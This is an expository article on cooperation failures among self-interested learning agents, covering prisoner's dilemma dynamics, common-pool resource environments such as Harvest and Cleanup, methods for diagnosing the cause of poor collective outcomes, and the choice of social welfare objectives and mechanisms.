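# Social objectives and coordination mechanisms for systems of self-interested learning agents

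## Why agents that each do well can do badly together

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers whose actions affect one another's results. Here, an agent is a program that chooses actions and adjusts its behaviour to raise its own reward, a number that scores how well things went for it. Often no agent is trying to raise the group's total reward, so all of them can do their own jobs well and still end up with less than they could have had together. Economists study the same problem among people in overfishing, congestion and free-riding. In mechanism design, a branch of economics, a designer starts from the outcome they want and works backwards to rules under which self-interested parties would produce it. When the parties are learning programs, the designer can sometimes change the reward and the training as well as the rules.

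A shared fishery is the textbook case, and *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) simulates one. A lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month five fishers privately choose a catch, and whatever they leave doubles, up to 100 tons. If together they take 50 tons from a full lake, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, so each fisher can catch 10 tons a month indefinitely, or 120 a year. A fisher who takes 20 tons one month gains that month, but the smaller stock that follows hurts all five. If all five take 20 tons in the first month, they empty the lake, and each ends the year with 20 tons instead of 120.

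Piatti and colleagues replaced the fishers with large language models, which can negotiate in text and choose a catch. Many of the models of that time emptied the lake in the first month. The best model kept the fishery, or one of two equivalent resources, alive for all twelve months in 53% of runs. Newer models do better. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran eight of them in a version where an agent that cannot cover its living costs drops out. Without any rule-making, 72.5% of runs lasted the full twelve rounds, but only 52.5% did so without an agent starving. Similar overuse has already happened outside the laboratory. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, cite the crawlers that gather training data for language models, which knocked some small code-hosting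 sites offline because so many were downloading at once.

A fisher can overfish because it does not foresee that a smaller stock will hurt its own later catches. It can also foresee this and overfish anyway, because most of the damage falls on the others. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) shows how much a lack of foresight can explain. Four copies of a language model drew on a shared energy reserve, each instructed to keep its own supply going. When demand was 20% above the most that the reserve could replace in a round, 29 of 30 runs drained it. Yet computed agents that cared only about their own supply preserved the reserve when they weighted each later round at 95% of the one before. At 90% they drained it, much as the language models did. So self-interest alone does not drain a shared reserve, and better planning would have helped here. Planning cannot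 fix the overuse that occurs because the damage falls on others, which is easiest to see when there are no future rounds.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Formally, a game consists of the agents, the actions each can take, and the reward each receives for every combination of actions. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it has observed. If there is only one round and nothing to observe, the policy is a probability for each action. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the reward of the agent choosing the row.

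| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, defecting gives a reward of 4 and cooperating gives 3. If the other agent defects, defecting gives 1 and cooperating gives 0. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines one action as strictly dominating another when it gives a higher reward whatever the other agents do, so defection is the dominant action here. A self-interested agent, which maximises only its own reward, therefore defects without needing to predict what its partner will do. Its partner does the same, and each gets 1.

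Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no single agent gains by changing its own. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a Nash equilibrium in terms that suit learning programs, as a point where one more step of improvement by any single agent changes nothing. Such a point is stable but not necessarily good for the agents. Here, moving to mutual cooperation would triple both rewards. That would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off, but an agent that cooperates alone sees its reward drop from 1 to 0.

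The loss arises because each agent ignores how its action affects the other's reward. An agent that switches from cooperating to defecting gains 1, whatever the other does. The other agent loses 3: it falls from 3 to 0 if it was cooperating, and from 4 to 1 if it was defecting. Each switch to defection therefore lowers welfare, the sum of both rewards, by 2. Economists call the other agent's loss an externality, a gain or loss from one agent's action that falls on others instead of on the agent itself.

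### Greed and fear

Two separate temptations are at work in that table. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, measure greed as the extra reward from exploiting a cooperator, 4 minus 3, and fear as the reward saved by not being the one exploited, 1 minus 0. Both equal 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. A game can have one without the other and still be a social dilemma, a situation in which all prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, yet each has some reason to defect. (The formal definition adds that mutual cooperation must also beat being exploited, and beat taking turns at exploiting each other. In *Fairness over Equality* (2026) the conditions apply to each agent separately, since the two need not have the same payoffs.)

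A game with greed but no fear is called chicken, after drivers who race towards each other and lose face if they swerve. Swerving is the cooperative action.

| Chicken | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Greed is 1 again, but fear is 0 − 1 = −1 because giving way to a defector is better than crashing. With fixed actions, the stable outcomes are the two in which exactly one agent gives way. The stag hunt has fear but no greed. Catching a stag takes both hunters, but either can catch a hare alone.

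| Stag hunt | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the stag hunt, a player who defects against a cooperating partner does worse than by cooperating, so greed is −1 and the only reason to defect is doubt about the partner. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. A believable assurance that the partner will cooperate solves the stag hunt, but it changes nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting against a cooperator still yields 4 rather than 3.

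### What learning does to the two agents

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its policy from reward alone. It acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that brought more reward. Policy-gradient methods, a large family of such algorithms, estimate how a slight change in the policy would change the expected reward, then move the policy a small step in the direction that raises it. Independent learners each do this for their own reward and treat the other agents as part of a fixed environment.

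Let *x* be the probability that an agent cooperates and *y* the probability that its partner does. Weighting the four cells of the prisoner's dilemma by their probabilities gives the agent's expected reward:

3*xy* + 0·*x*(1 − *y*) + 4(1 − *x*)*y* + 1·(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) = 1 − *x* + 3*y*

The agent controls only *x*, which enters its reward with a minus sign, so its gradient is −1 whatever the partner does. Its reward rises with *y* at a rate of 3, but only the partner controls *y*. Suppose both agents start at one half, where each earns 2, and both take a step of 0.1 down to 0.4. An agent that moved alone would now earn 2.1, but because both moved, each earns 1.8. The gradient is still −1, so they keep stepping down, and after five steps in total both always defect and earn 1. Welfare is 2 + 2*x* + 2*y*, so a pair of learners following its gradient would have increased *x* and *y* instead.

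*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) proves this for whole populations, in a family of games that includes the one above. Cooperating lowers the learner's payoff in the current round by a fixed amount, and in the averaged dynamics a population of learners without memory converges to pure defection, whether each learner keeps one partner or draws a new one every round.

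Greed and fear determine how agents learn in the other two games, since the gradient in all three is −(greed × *y* + fear × (1 − *y*)). In the stag hunt the gradient is 2*y* − 1, so two learners that both start above one half reach full cooperation, and two that both start below it end up defecting. In chicken it is 1 − 2*y*, which pushes each agent away from whatever its partner mostly does, until one always cooperates and the other always defects. Baumann and colleagues ran simple gradient learners on versions of all three games, and without outside incentives the pairs failed to reach stable mutual cooperation in any of them.

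Cleverer algorithms than gradient ascent can also lead agents to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. A no-regret learner is an agent whose average reward in the long run is at least that of its best fixed action in hindsight. Many different algorithms meet this demanding standard. In the prisoner's dilemma, given the partner's past moves, always defecting would have earned the agent exactly 1 more in every round in which it cooperated, so its total regret is the number of those rounds. Its average regret can therefore go to zero only if the fraction of rounds in which it cooperates does too. But this comparison holds the partner's moves fixed, which leaves out the possibility that the partner would have behaved differently towards a different agent.

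### Whether more skill helps

A better optimiser reaches defection sooner. Piche and colleagues tested this by using standard reinforcement learning to train language models from several families in two bargaining games and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, whose actions were renamed A and B so that the models could not repeat the textbook answer. In the repeated dilemma, every model started with a higher reward than mutual defection gives and gradually fell to that level. One model ended with a reward of 1.0 per round, compared with 2.96 when its training took account of how its actions affect the other learner.

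This is worse than the one-step calculation suggests. In a repeated game an agent can answer defection with defection, so lasting cooperation can also be an equilibrium, but the learners did not reach it. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) reports the same failure in small policies that remembered only the previous round, even when the starting state was mutual cooperation. These policies cooperated reliably only when the payoffs made cooperation dominant, which removes the dilemma. The paper's explanation is that constant defection is a simple policy and more starting points lead to it.

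Language models that have not been trained on the game's payoffs are harder to predict. The recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tried all defected in single-round dilemmas. For repeated play, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5% across 25 models, and a model's developer predicted its rate better than its size or reasoning ability did. The models of Piche and colleagues also tended to cooperate, but training on reward removed that tendency.

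More reasoning does not reliably make agents cooperate either. In the public goods games of *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), where each agent can pay into a pot that benefits everyone, reasoning models cooperated less than other models. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that, in the energy reserve, greater reasoning effort sharply reduced the shortfall for one model family and made no clear difference for the other two. The most likely explanation is that skill helps agents that are harming themselves by mistake, which would fit the progress in the fishery, but does little when an agent's own reward favours defection.

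The gradient argument has a limit when a partner reciprocates, because cooperating more now brings more cooperation back later. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) shows that cooperating is worthwhile if it raises the partner's chance of cooperating, compared with defecting, by more than the ratio of cost to benefit, which is one third for the payoffs above. In the paper's simulations of 2,500 selfish gradient learners, everyone ended up defecting when all learned at the same rate. When the rates varied widely around the same average, the population settled on reciprocating cooperation with some forgiveness and came close to the best collective payoff, because slow learners kept reciprocating long enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the rest. Selfish learning can therefore end well, but a fleet of identical programs with identical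 settings lacks this variation in learning rates.

### What a designer can change

Getting a better result reliably requires changing something in this setup. In the formula 1 − *x* + 3*y*, cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1, so any change that adds more than 1 to its payoff for cooperating reverses the gradient. The required addition is much smaller than the 3 that the partner gains when the agent cooperates.

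A designer who builds the agents can change their rewards so that each counts some of its effect on others, or change their training so that each learns how its behaviour affects what its partners learn. A designer who runs the marketplace or network where other people's agents meet usually can't do either, but can add a mechanism, a rule that changes the agents' payments, information, options or commitments. A mechanism might charge agents for defecting, let them pay each other to cooperate, or reveal how a partner has treated others. It might also let both agents delegate their choice to a third party that cooperates only if both delegate. Tewolde and colleagues compared four mechanisms: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. They chose these because they leave the agents as selfish as before, let them take any action they could in the original game, and add no reward from outside.

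## Finding out which kind of failure a system has

No single remedy works on every system, because a poor collective result can have any of three causes. The agents' incentives may conflict, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The game may have several equilibria and the agents may have settled in a bad one, like two stag hunters who each expect the other to go after a hare. Or the agents may have failed to learn something that would have benefited each of them, like the language models that drained their own energy reserve. More training can fix this last problem, but not a conflict of incentives.

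*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) makes a related distinction. When a team shares one reward, the main difficulty is working out whose action earned it. Agents with their own rewards can each learn more easily, but the game usually has many equilibria that are worse than what the group could achieve.

### Cooperation as a property of a whole policy

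Taking a fish does little harm when the lake is full and a lot when it is nearly empty, so cooperation in a fishery depends on how an agent behaves over time rather than on any single action. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) therefore applies the words "cooperate" and "defect" to policies. A sequential social dilemma is a game played over many steps in which a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting policies earn payoffs that satisfy the inequalities of an ordinary social dilemma.

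Checking this requires examples of both kinds of policy. Leibo and colleagues chose a behaviour they could count, such as how often an agent attacks, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold counted as cooperative, those above the upper one as defecting, and those in between as neither. They then had sampled policies play each other in every pairing and averaged the rewards over whole episodes to get an empirical payoff matrix. If its entries were 3, 0, 4 and 1, the long game would contain the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, with both greed and fear.

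A matrix becomes unwieldy with more than two agents. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. Its two curves show what an agent earns by cooperating and by defecting, for each number of other agents that cooperate. The game is a dilemma if it meets two conditions. An agent must earn more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when it alone cooperates. It must also earn more by defecting than by cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) adds the condition that every switch to cooperation must raise welfare.

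### Gathering, Wolfpack, Harvest and Cleanup

The 2017 paper introduced two environments. In Gathering, two agents on a grid collect apples that give a reward of 1 each. Either can fire a beam at the other, and two hits take the target out of the game for a while. Hits give no reward, but removing the other agent leaves the shooter alone with the apples. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce or hits removed the target for a long time, and less where apples were abundant. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture gives more reward if both are close to it. The wolves hunted together more when this bonus was larger or when they could be farther from the prey and still count as close.

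Both games contain prisoner's dilemmas, but when Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, defection rose in Gathering and fell in Wolfpack. Their explanation is that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, while hunting as a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone. Agents in Gathering can therefore be peaceful because they are not capable enough to learn to attack. These networks had two layers of 32 units, so the levels of aggression are weak evidence about current systems, but the same ambiguity arises wherever one behaviour is harder to learn than the other.

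Later research mostly uses two other environments. Harvest, from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), poses the same dilemma as the fishery. Agents again collect apples, which grow back faster the more apples remain nearby. Once a patch is empty, nothing grows there for the rest of the episode.

In Cleanup, which Hughes and colleagues introduced, apples grow in a field that depends on a separate body of water. Waste builds up in the water and slows the apples' growth, and above a certain level it stops growth completely. Each episode starts just above that level, so no apples grow until an agent leaves the field to clean the water, which earns nothing. To confirm that both games were dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to cooperate in Harvest by stopping them from picking where apples were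 sparse, and forced some to defect in Cleanup by removing their ability to clean.

### Separate and joint training

Diagnosis starts with a baseline, obtained by training every agent on its own reward and recording welfare once it has stopped changing. Measuring welfare too early can mislead. In the Harvest runs of Perolat and colleagues, the agents at first moved almost at random, left many apples unpicked and achieved close to the highest welfare they would ever reach. After about 900 episodes they had become good enough at harvesting to pick the field bare, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as at the start. Welfare recovered from around episode 1,500, when agents learned to knock each other out of the game, which left fewer of them picking at any one time.

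Training one agent alone is an easy way to check whether the task is learnable. Perolat and colleagues found that a lone agent learned to harvest sustainably, so the difficulty of discovering the regrowth rule does not explain the group's collapse. Comparing agents with random play is less informative, because agents can do worse than random for different reasons. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) reports that independent learners did worse than random in a game where agents should take turns at winning. It attributes this to a failure to learn, since the benefit of letting another agent win arrives too many episodes later. The Harvest agents also did worse than random, but they did so because they had learned to harvest too well.

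The next step is to train the agents jointly on the sum of their rewards. Either one controller chooses everyone's actions, or each agent keeps its own policy and receives the group's total as a shared reward. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of such environments, used the shared reward. On an open Harvest map, the agents scored 67 with individual rewards and 420 with the shared reward. In Cleanup, the scores were 0 and 970.

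The joint score is only a lower bound on what the group could achieve. An agent with a common reward has trouble telling which of its own actions helped, and it can be rewarded for others' work while contributing nothing. In the same Cleanup experiments, agents that weighted every other agent's reward half as much as their own scored 1,780, almost twice the common-reward result. In Harvest, Willis and colleagues found that one agent alone collected more than seven agents with a team reward, so the seven would have collected more if six had stayed out of the way. The benchmark for separate training should therefore be the best welfare that any method has found.

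### Letting one agent deviate

A gap in welfare between separate and joint training does not show which kind of failure caused it. Separate learners can end up with a welfare of 2 in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, while joint training would reach 6 in the first and 8 in the second. One can tell the two games apart by starting from the jointly trained policies and retraining one agent on its own reward while the other stays frozen. In the prisoner's dilemma, the retrained agent learns to defect, which raises its reward from 3 to 4. In the stag hunt, defecting would lower its reward from 4 to 3, so it keeps cooperating.

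The same experiment also works at the bad outcome, with one cooperative policy placed among the separately trained agents. In both of these games, its reward falls from 1 to 0, which confirms that the bad outcome is an equilibrium. If the reward rises in another system, any of the agents there could have gained by cooperating but failed to learn to do so.

Willis and colleagues found such a case in Externality Mushrooms, a game intended as a dilemma. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2 split equally among all five agents, or 0.4 each. Red gives the eater more immediately, but eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later when the others eat the extra ones. Under standard training, the agents settled on red because the benefit of eating green came so much later. When Willis and colleagues started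 with one agent and added the others gradually, the agents learned to eat green ones while still maximising only their own rewards. Making the agents share rewards after that lowered welfare slightly.

A Schelling diagram is a quicker version of both deviation experiments. Its right-hand end shows whether an agent gets more reward by defecting when everyone else cooperates, and its left-hand end shows whether it gets more by cooperating when nobody else does. But the diagram compares only the policies someone has put into it. In the open Harvest map of *SocialJax*, an agent whose partners all cooperated did better by cooperating too, which makes the game look like a stag hunt. In the Harvest version of Willis and colleagues, defecting always gave more reward. The two versions use different maps and different policies to represent cooperation. An agent that trains freely against frozen partners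 might also find a milder defection than either diagram includes, such as taking more than its share without ever emptying a patch. The full experiment is therefore still worth running when the diagram suggests that cooperation is safe.

### Starting from the good outcome

The last test starts all the agents at the good outcome, gives each its own reward and lets them learn. If they stay there, the original problem was reaching it. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, show how hard that can be. In one stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 1 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter loses 10. Their theorem implies that two policy-gradient learners with random starting policies learn to hunt the stag together at most 16% of the time. If the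 lone stag hunter loses 100 instead, the limit is about 2%.

The method trained pairs of agents on randomly altered payoffs, scored the resulting policies in the original game, and continued training the best pair there. In a simple stag hunt, ten altered games are enough to find the good equilibrium with probability above 99%. The final round of training also tests whether the best pair's policies are stable in the original game, since policies that suit the altered payoffs may not be.

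The results combine as follows.

| Cause | One agent defects from the good outcome | One agent cooperates at the bad outcome | Agents that start from the good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting incentives | Gains (3 to 4 in the prisoner's dilemma) | Usually loses (1 to 0) | Leave it |
| Bad equilibrium | Loses (4 to 3 in the stag hunt) | Loses (1 to 0) | Stay |
| Failure to learn | Loses | Gains | Stay |

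The "usually" allows for games like chicken, where a lone cooperator gains but each agent would rather someone else gave way. Cleanup is often a game of this kind. The last column also needs care in repeated games, where learners can abandon mutual cooperation even though it is an equilibrium. This shows that cooperation is unstable under that learning algorithm, but a different algorithm might sustain it.

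A designer who cannot retrain the agents, as with most commercial language models, has to rely on swapping them in and out and reading what they write. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight recent models in versions of Cleanup and Harvest whose rules the agents had to discover over five trials. Every team exhausted the Harvest apples, although the agents' knowledge of the payoffs kept growing. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept the orchard alive longest because they worked out that they should wait for regrowth, but from the third trial almost all of these agents decided that restraint was not worthwhile. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". A single Opus agent playing with four other models gave up restraint as well. This suggests that the cause was fear of the other agents rather than ignorance of the rules. Nobody tested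 whether the agents would have kept to restraint if all had started with it.

### When a known dilemma is not one

A diagnosis holds only for the number of agents it was made with. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained two, four and eight agents in Harvest, both separately and under one joint controller. With two agents, separate training gave higher welfare than joint training. They attribute this to the grid being wide enough for two agents to keep out of each other's way, which left little conflict to resolve. With four and eight agents, binding contracts did raise welfare above the level of separate training.

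The two-agent result should be read with caution because a joint controller could have copied the separate policies exactly. Its lower score therefore means that its training fell short, and there may be a better outcome that neither method found. But Willis and colleagues saw the same dependence on group size in their own Harvest runs. Groups of two to four separately trained agents kept the apples growing in all five repetitions, while groups of five to seven collapsed.

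The number of agents matters because it determines each agent's share of a loss to the group. Suppose that picking an apple too early gives the picker 1 apple but deprives the group of 4.5 later apples (an illustrative figure), with the loss spread evenly. With four agents, the picker's share of the loss is about 1.1, so a far-sighted selfish agent leaves the apple alone. With five agents, its share is 0.9, so it picks the apple, although the group still loses 4.5.

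Crowding matters as well as the number of agents. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) studies two agents on an 8-by-8 grid with a single tree of 16 apples. With ordinary individual rewards, both agents crowded into the same corner, competed for the same apples and often ate the last one. The experiment also removed apples and slowed their regrowth partway through, so selfishness does not explain all of the depletion. Still, a designer who tests a few agents in a roomy environment can miss a dilemma that appears when the system fills up, and should repeat the tests as the system grows.

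A system can have more than one of these failures. It makes sense to fix a failure to learn first, because agents that cannot connect an action with its later effects may not respond to incentives that depend on those effects.

| Failure | Remedies that can address it | What the designer must control |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting incentives | Rewards that count an agent's effect on others; training among other learners | The agents' rewards or training |
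| Conflicting incentives | Charges, contracts, or a planner that sets incentives | Payments, and a reliable record of what each agent did |
| Conflicting incentives | Repetition, reputation or mediators | Who meets whom, what they can see, and what they can commit to |
| Bad equilibrium | Good starting policies, temporarily altered rewards, or a shared recommendation | The start of training, or a signal that reaches every agent |
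| Failure to learn | Adding agents gradually, planning further ahead, or clearer credit for each action | The training, or the choice of model and the information it receives |
| No failure at the current size | None yet; repeat the tests as the system grows | The ability to measure welfare and run trials |

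## Choosing what counts as a good collective outcome

A designer who wants to remedy a conflict of incentives has to choose a social objective, which is the function of all the agents' rewards that the remedy should increase. Research on learning agents mostly uses welfare, the sum of all rewards, but there are other options, such as the reward of the worse-off agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is best under all the common objectives, but the second-best outcome depends on the objective. When both agents defect, each gets 1. A remedy that makes only one of them cooperate gives that agent 0 and the other 4, which raises welfare from 2 to 4 but lowers the worse-off agent's reward from 1 to 0.

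### The sum, the minimum and the product

Let *r*ᵢ be the total reward of agent *i* over an episode with *n* agents.

| Objective | Formula | Also called |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ | Utilitarian welfare |
| Minimum | min(*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ) | Egalitarian or maximin welfare |
| Product | *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ | Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash |

Pareto efficiency is a weaker standard. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no achievable alternative makes at least one agent better off without making another worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual defection is inefficient. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the outcome is efficient because any other outcome would be worse for the defector.

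An equal outcome can be worse for everyone than an unequal one. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example with two people and three goods. The first person values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. If the first person gets the third good, the second person gets the first good, and the remaining good is thrown away, each ends up with a value of 35. If the first person instead gets the first good and the second person gets the other two, they end up with 45 and 65, so both are better off.

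A hypothetical episode of Cleanup with three agents shows how far the objectives can diverge. Apples grow only if an agent cleans the water, and agents that take turns cleaning lose time walking between the water and the field.

| Arrangement | Rewards | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent cleans for ever | 0, 12, 12 | **24** | 0 | 0 |
| All take turns | 7, 7, 7 | 21 | **7** | 343 |
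| One agent does most of the cleaning | 5, 9, 9 | 23 | 5 | **405** |

Each objective is highest for a different arrangement, and Pareto efficiency doesn't rank the arrangements, because moving from any row to any other makes somebody worse off. The sum takes no account of who gets what. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that it is the same whether half a population has 1 and the other half 0, or everyone has 0.5. The minimum and the product have the opposite problem, because a single agent with nothing brings both to 0, however well the others do.

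The minimum and the product can be hard to learn from. If one agent in a polluted Cleanup game starts cleaning, the apples grow and the sum rises, but the cleaner still has 0, so the minimum and the product don't change. Under the minimum, (5, 9, 9) and (5, 5, 5) are also equally good. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), which scores agents that allocate medical resources, cites the philosopher John Rawls for a version that puts the worst-off first and considers gains to others only afterwards.

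Much of this disagreement goes away if agents can transfer reward to each other. If one agent always cleans and each of the other two gives it 4 of its 12, all three have 8. The sum is still 24, the minimum rises to 8 and the product to 512, so this outcome is the best by all three objectives. The designer can first maximize the total and then decide how to divide it. This works only if a unit of reward is worth the same to whoever holds it. The agents must also make the transfers, and under contracts they may agree to a very unfair division.

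### Reward scales, zero points and who is counted

Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by ten does not change which policy is best for it, so developers can choose the units freely. Suppose the first agent's developer uses units ten times smaller, so that its 0, 7 and 5 become 0, 70 and 50. Without payments, the sums are now 24, 84 and 68, so taking turns comes first. The minimums are 0, 7 and 9, so the mixture comes first. The products of the last two rows are ten times larger, so their order stays the same. *FairFRESH* (2026), on dividing food within a household, explains that the choice that maximises the product does not depend on how rewards compare across members. By contrast, the sum can favour a member whose numbers have been scaled up, and the minimum can favour a member whose numbers have been scaled down.

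The product needs a meaningful zero instead. In Nash's theory of bargaining, zero is what each party gets if they fail to agree. If the cleaner could earn 4 elsewhere, its gains from the three arrangements would be −4, 3 and 1. Taking turns would then have a product of 3 × 7 × 7 = 147 and the mixture only 1 × 9 × 9 = 81, which reverses the choice. The minimum also depends on the zero point. Giving the cleaner an unconditional bonus of 5 would raise the minimum to 9 under the mixture but leave it at 7 under taking turns. Only the sum ranks the arrangements the same way after such shifts, because each shift changes every arrangement's total by the same amount.

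All three objectives also depend on whose rewards go into the formula. In *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026) simulated four competing firms under a scheme of taxes and subsidies. The scheme improved an objective built from the firms' profits and left no firm worse off, but all four prices rose, one from 3.26 to 4.23. The objective did not include the customers who would pay those prices. Leaving out agents inside the system can also mislead. In the Harvest runs of Willis and colleagues, a lone agent collected more than a team of seven, so an average over only the agents still picking would make shutting out the other six look like a success for everyone.

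### What Harsanyi and Arrow proved

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published an argument for adding. It concerns lotteries, meaning choices whose outcome depends on chance. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a fixed population and three conditions:

1. The overall ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory, so it orders them by the probability-weighted average of some score.
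2. Each individual's own ranking does so too.
3. If every individual finds one lottery at least as good as another, it is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if someone strictly prefers it.

It follows that the overall ranking orders lotteries by a sum of the individuals' expected utilities, provided each utility is on a suitable scale.

The Cleanup agents show why the other objectives fail. Suppose the three agents draw lots to decide who always cleans. Each expects a reward of 8, so they all prefer the draw to taking turns, which gives each of them 7. But whoever loses the draw gets 0, so the minimum and the product of the rewards are both 0 whatever the result. A designer who averages either one over the possible results therefore chooses taking turns, which breaks the third condition. If the designer instead takes the minimum of the expected rewards, the draw scores 8 even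 though each of its three possible results scores 0. The average of those scores is 0, so this breaks the first condition.

The reasonableness of the first condition is disputed. Ranking outcomes by the sum makes drawing lots no better than always appointing the same cleaner, since the total is 24 either way. Greaves cites the economist Peter Diamond among those who doubt that an impartial ranking should rank the two equally. She mainly addresses an objection from Amartya Sen and John Weymark that a utility derived from choices between lotteries need not measure well-being. She replies that "well-being" had no precise scale of its own that could differ from that utility's. Learning agents that maximise expected reward meet the second condition by construction, but the designer must still judge whether a high reward means that anything good has happened, for instance to the person an agent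 works for.

The theorem also does not make one agent's unit of reward equal to another's. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that it cannot guarantee equal weights unless the reward scales are already meaningful, and *Measure of Morality* (2025) adds impartiality between individuals as an assumption. However, *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that the theorem's conclusion holds approximately when its conditions nearly hold.

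According to Kenneth Arrow's theorem, when there are three or more alternatives, no procedure for turning individual rankings alone into a collective ordering can meet four modest-looking conditions at once (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). The conditions are that the procedure works for any set of individual rankings, respects unanimous preferences, orders any two alternatives based only on how individuals rank those two, and lets no individual dictate the result.

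Majority voting, for example, would choose permanent cleaning in the three-agent game, because two agents rank it first. Rankings alone don't show that the third agent would lose everything. Arrow deliberately excluded such information. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) quotes his view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", which Harsanyi disputed. Arrow's theorem therefore does not rule out the sum, minimum or product of the rewards, which all depend on the rewards' size. It does apply when a designer can learn only how agents rank the options, as may happen when other companies built the agents and keep their reward functions private.

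### What agents will accept

Agents that are free to leave limit what a designer can achieve. A mechanism is individually rational if no agent ends up worse off than it would by staying out. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each agent gets 1 without a mechanism, this requirement excludes any scheme that leaves one of them with 0.

Yan and colleagues consider payments made only between the agents, which redistribute reward without changing the total. They show that if every agent must end with at least its baseline reward, the total must be at least the sum of the baselines. This holds whatever the designer's objective is. Even a designer who cares only about the lowest individual reward must keep the total high enough to give every agent its baseline.

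The main theorem concerns games with continuous actions, in which each agent's reward and the objective satisfy certain concavity conditions. With three or more agents, the condition on the total is the only limit, and payments that are linear-quadratic functions of the agents' actions are enough to make the best permitted outcome a Nash equilibrium. With two agents, a further restriction rules out some outcomes that meet the condition on the total.

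The payments leave each agent with its baseline reward plus a chosen share of the surplus, the amount by which the new total exceeds the old. Suppose the three Cleanup agents would earn 2 each without a scheme, and permanent cleaning by one of them raises the total to 24. The surplus is then 18, and with equal shares each agent should end with 2 + 6 = 8. The cleaner, who earns nothing before the payments, receives 8, and the other two, who earn 12 each, pay 4 each.

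A designer may also favour one agent by giving its reward a larger weight in the sum. Yan and colleagues found that this can leave nobody better off, including the favoured agent, which they call the agent priority paradox. In the four-firm example, the weights were 1, 10, 13 and 4 (divided by 28). The outcome with the highest weighted sum had a total profit of −0.23, compared with 4.16 without any scheme, so there was no way to compensate all the firms. The best permitted outcome had the same total as the baseline, so there was no surplus to share, and after payments each firm had what it started with. In a three-firm example, the range of weights that left a surplus narrowed as the firms affected one another more strongly.

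The paradox arises because the weighted objective counts profits before the payments, so it can rise even when no firm is better off after them. A designer who wants to help one agent would do better to maximise the unweighted sum and give that agent a larger share of the surplus. In Cleanup, the favoured agent could get up to 20 while the others kept their 2.

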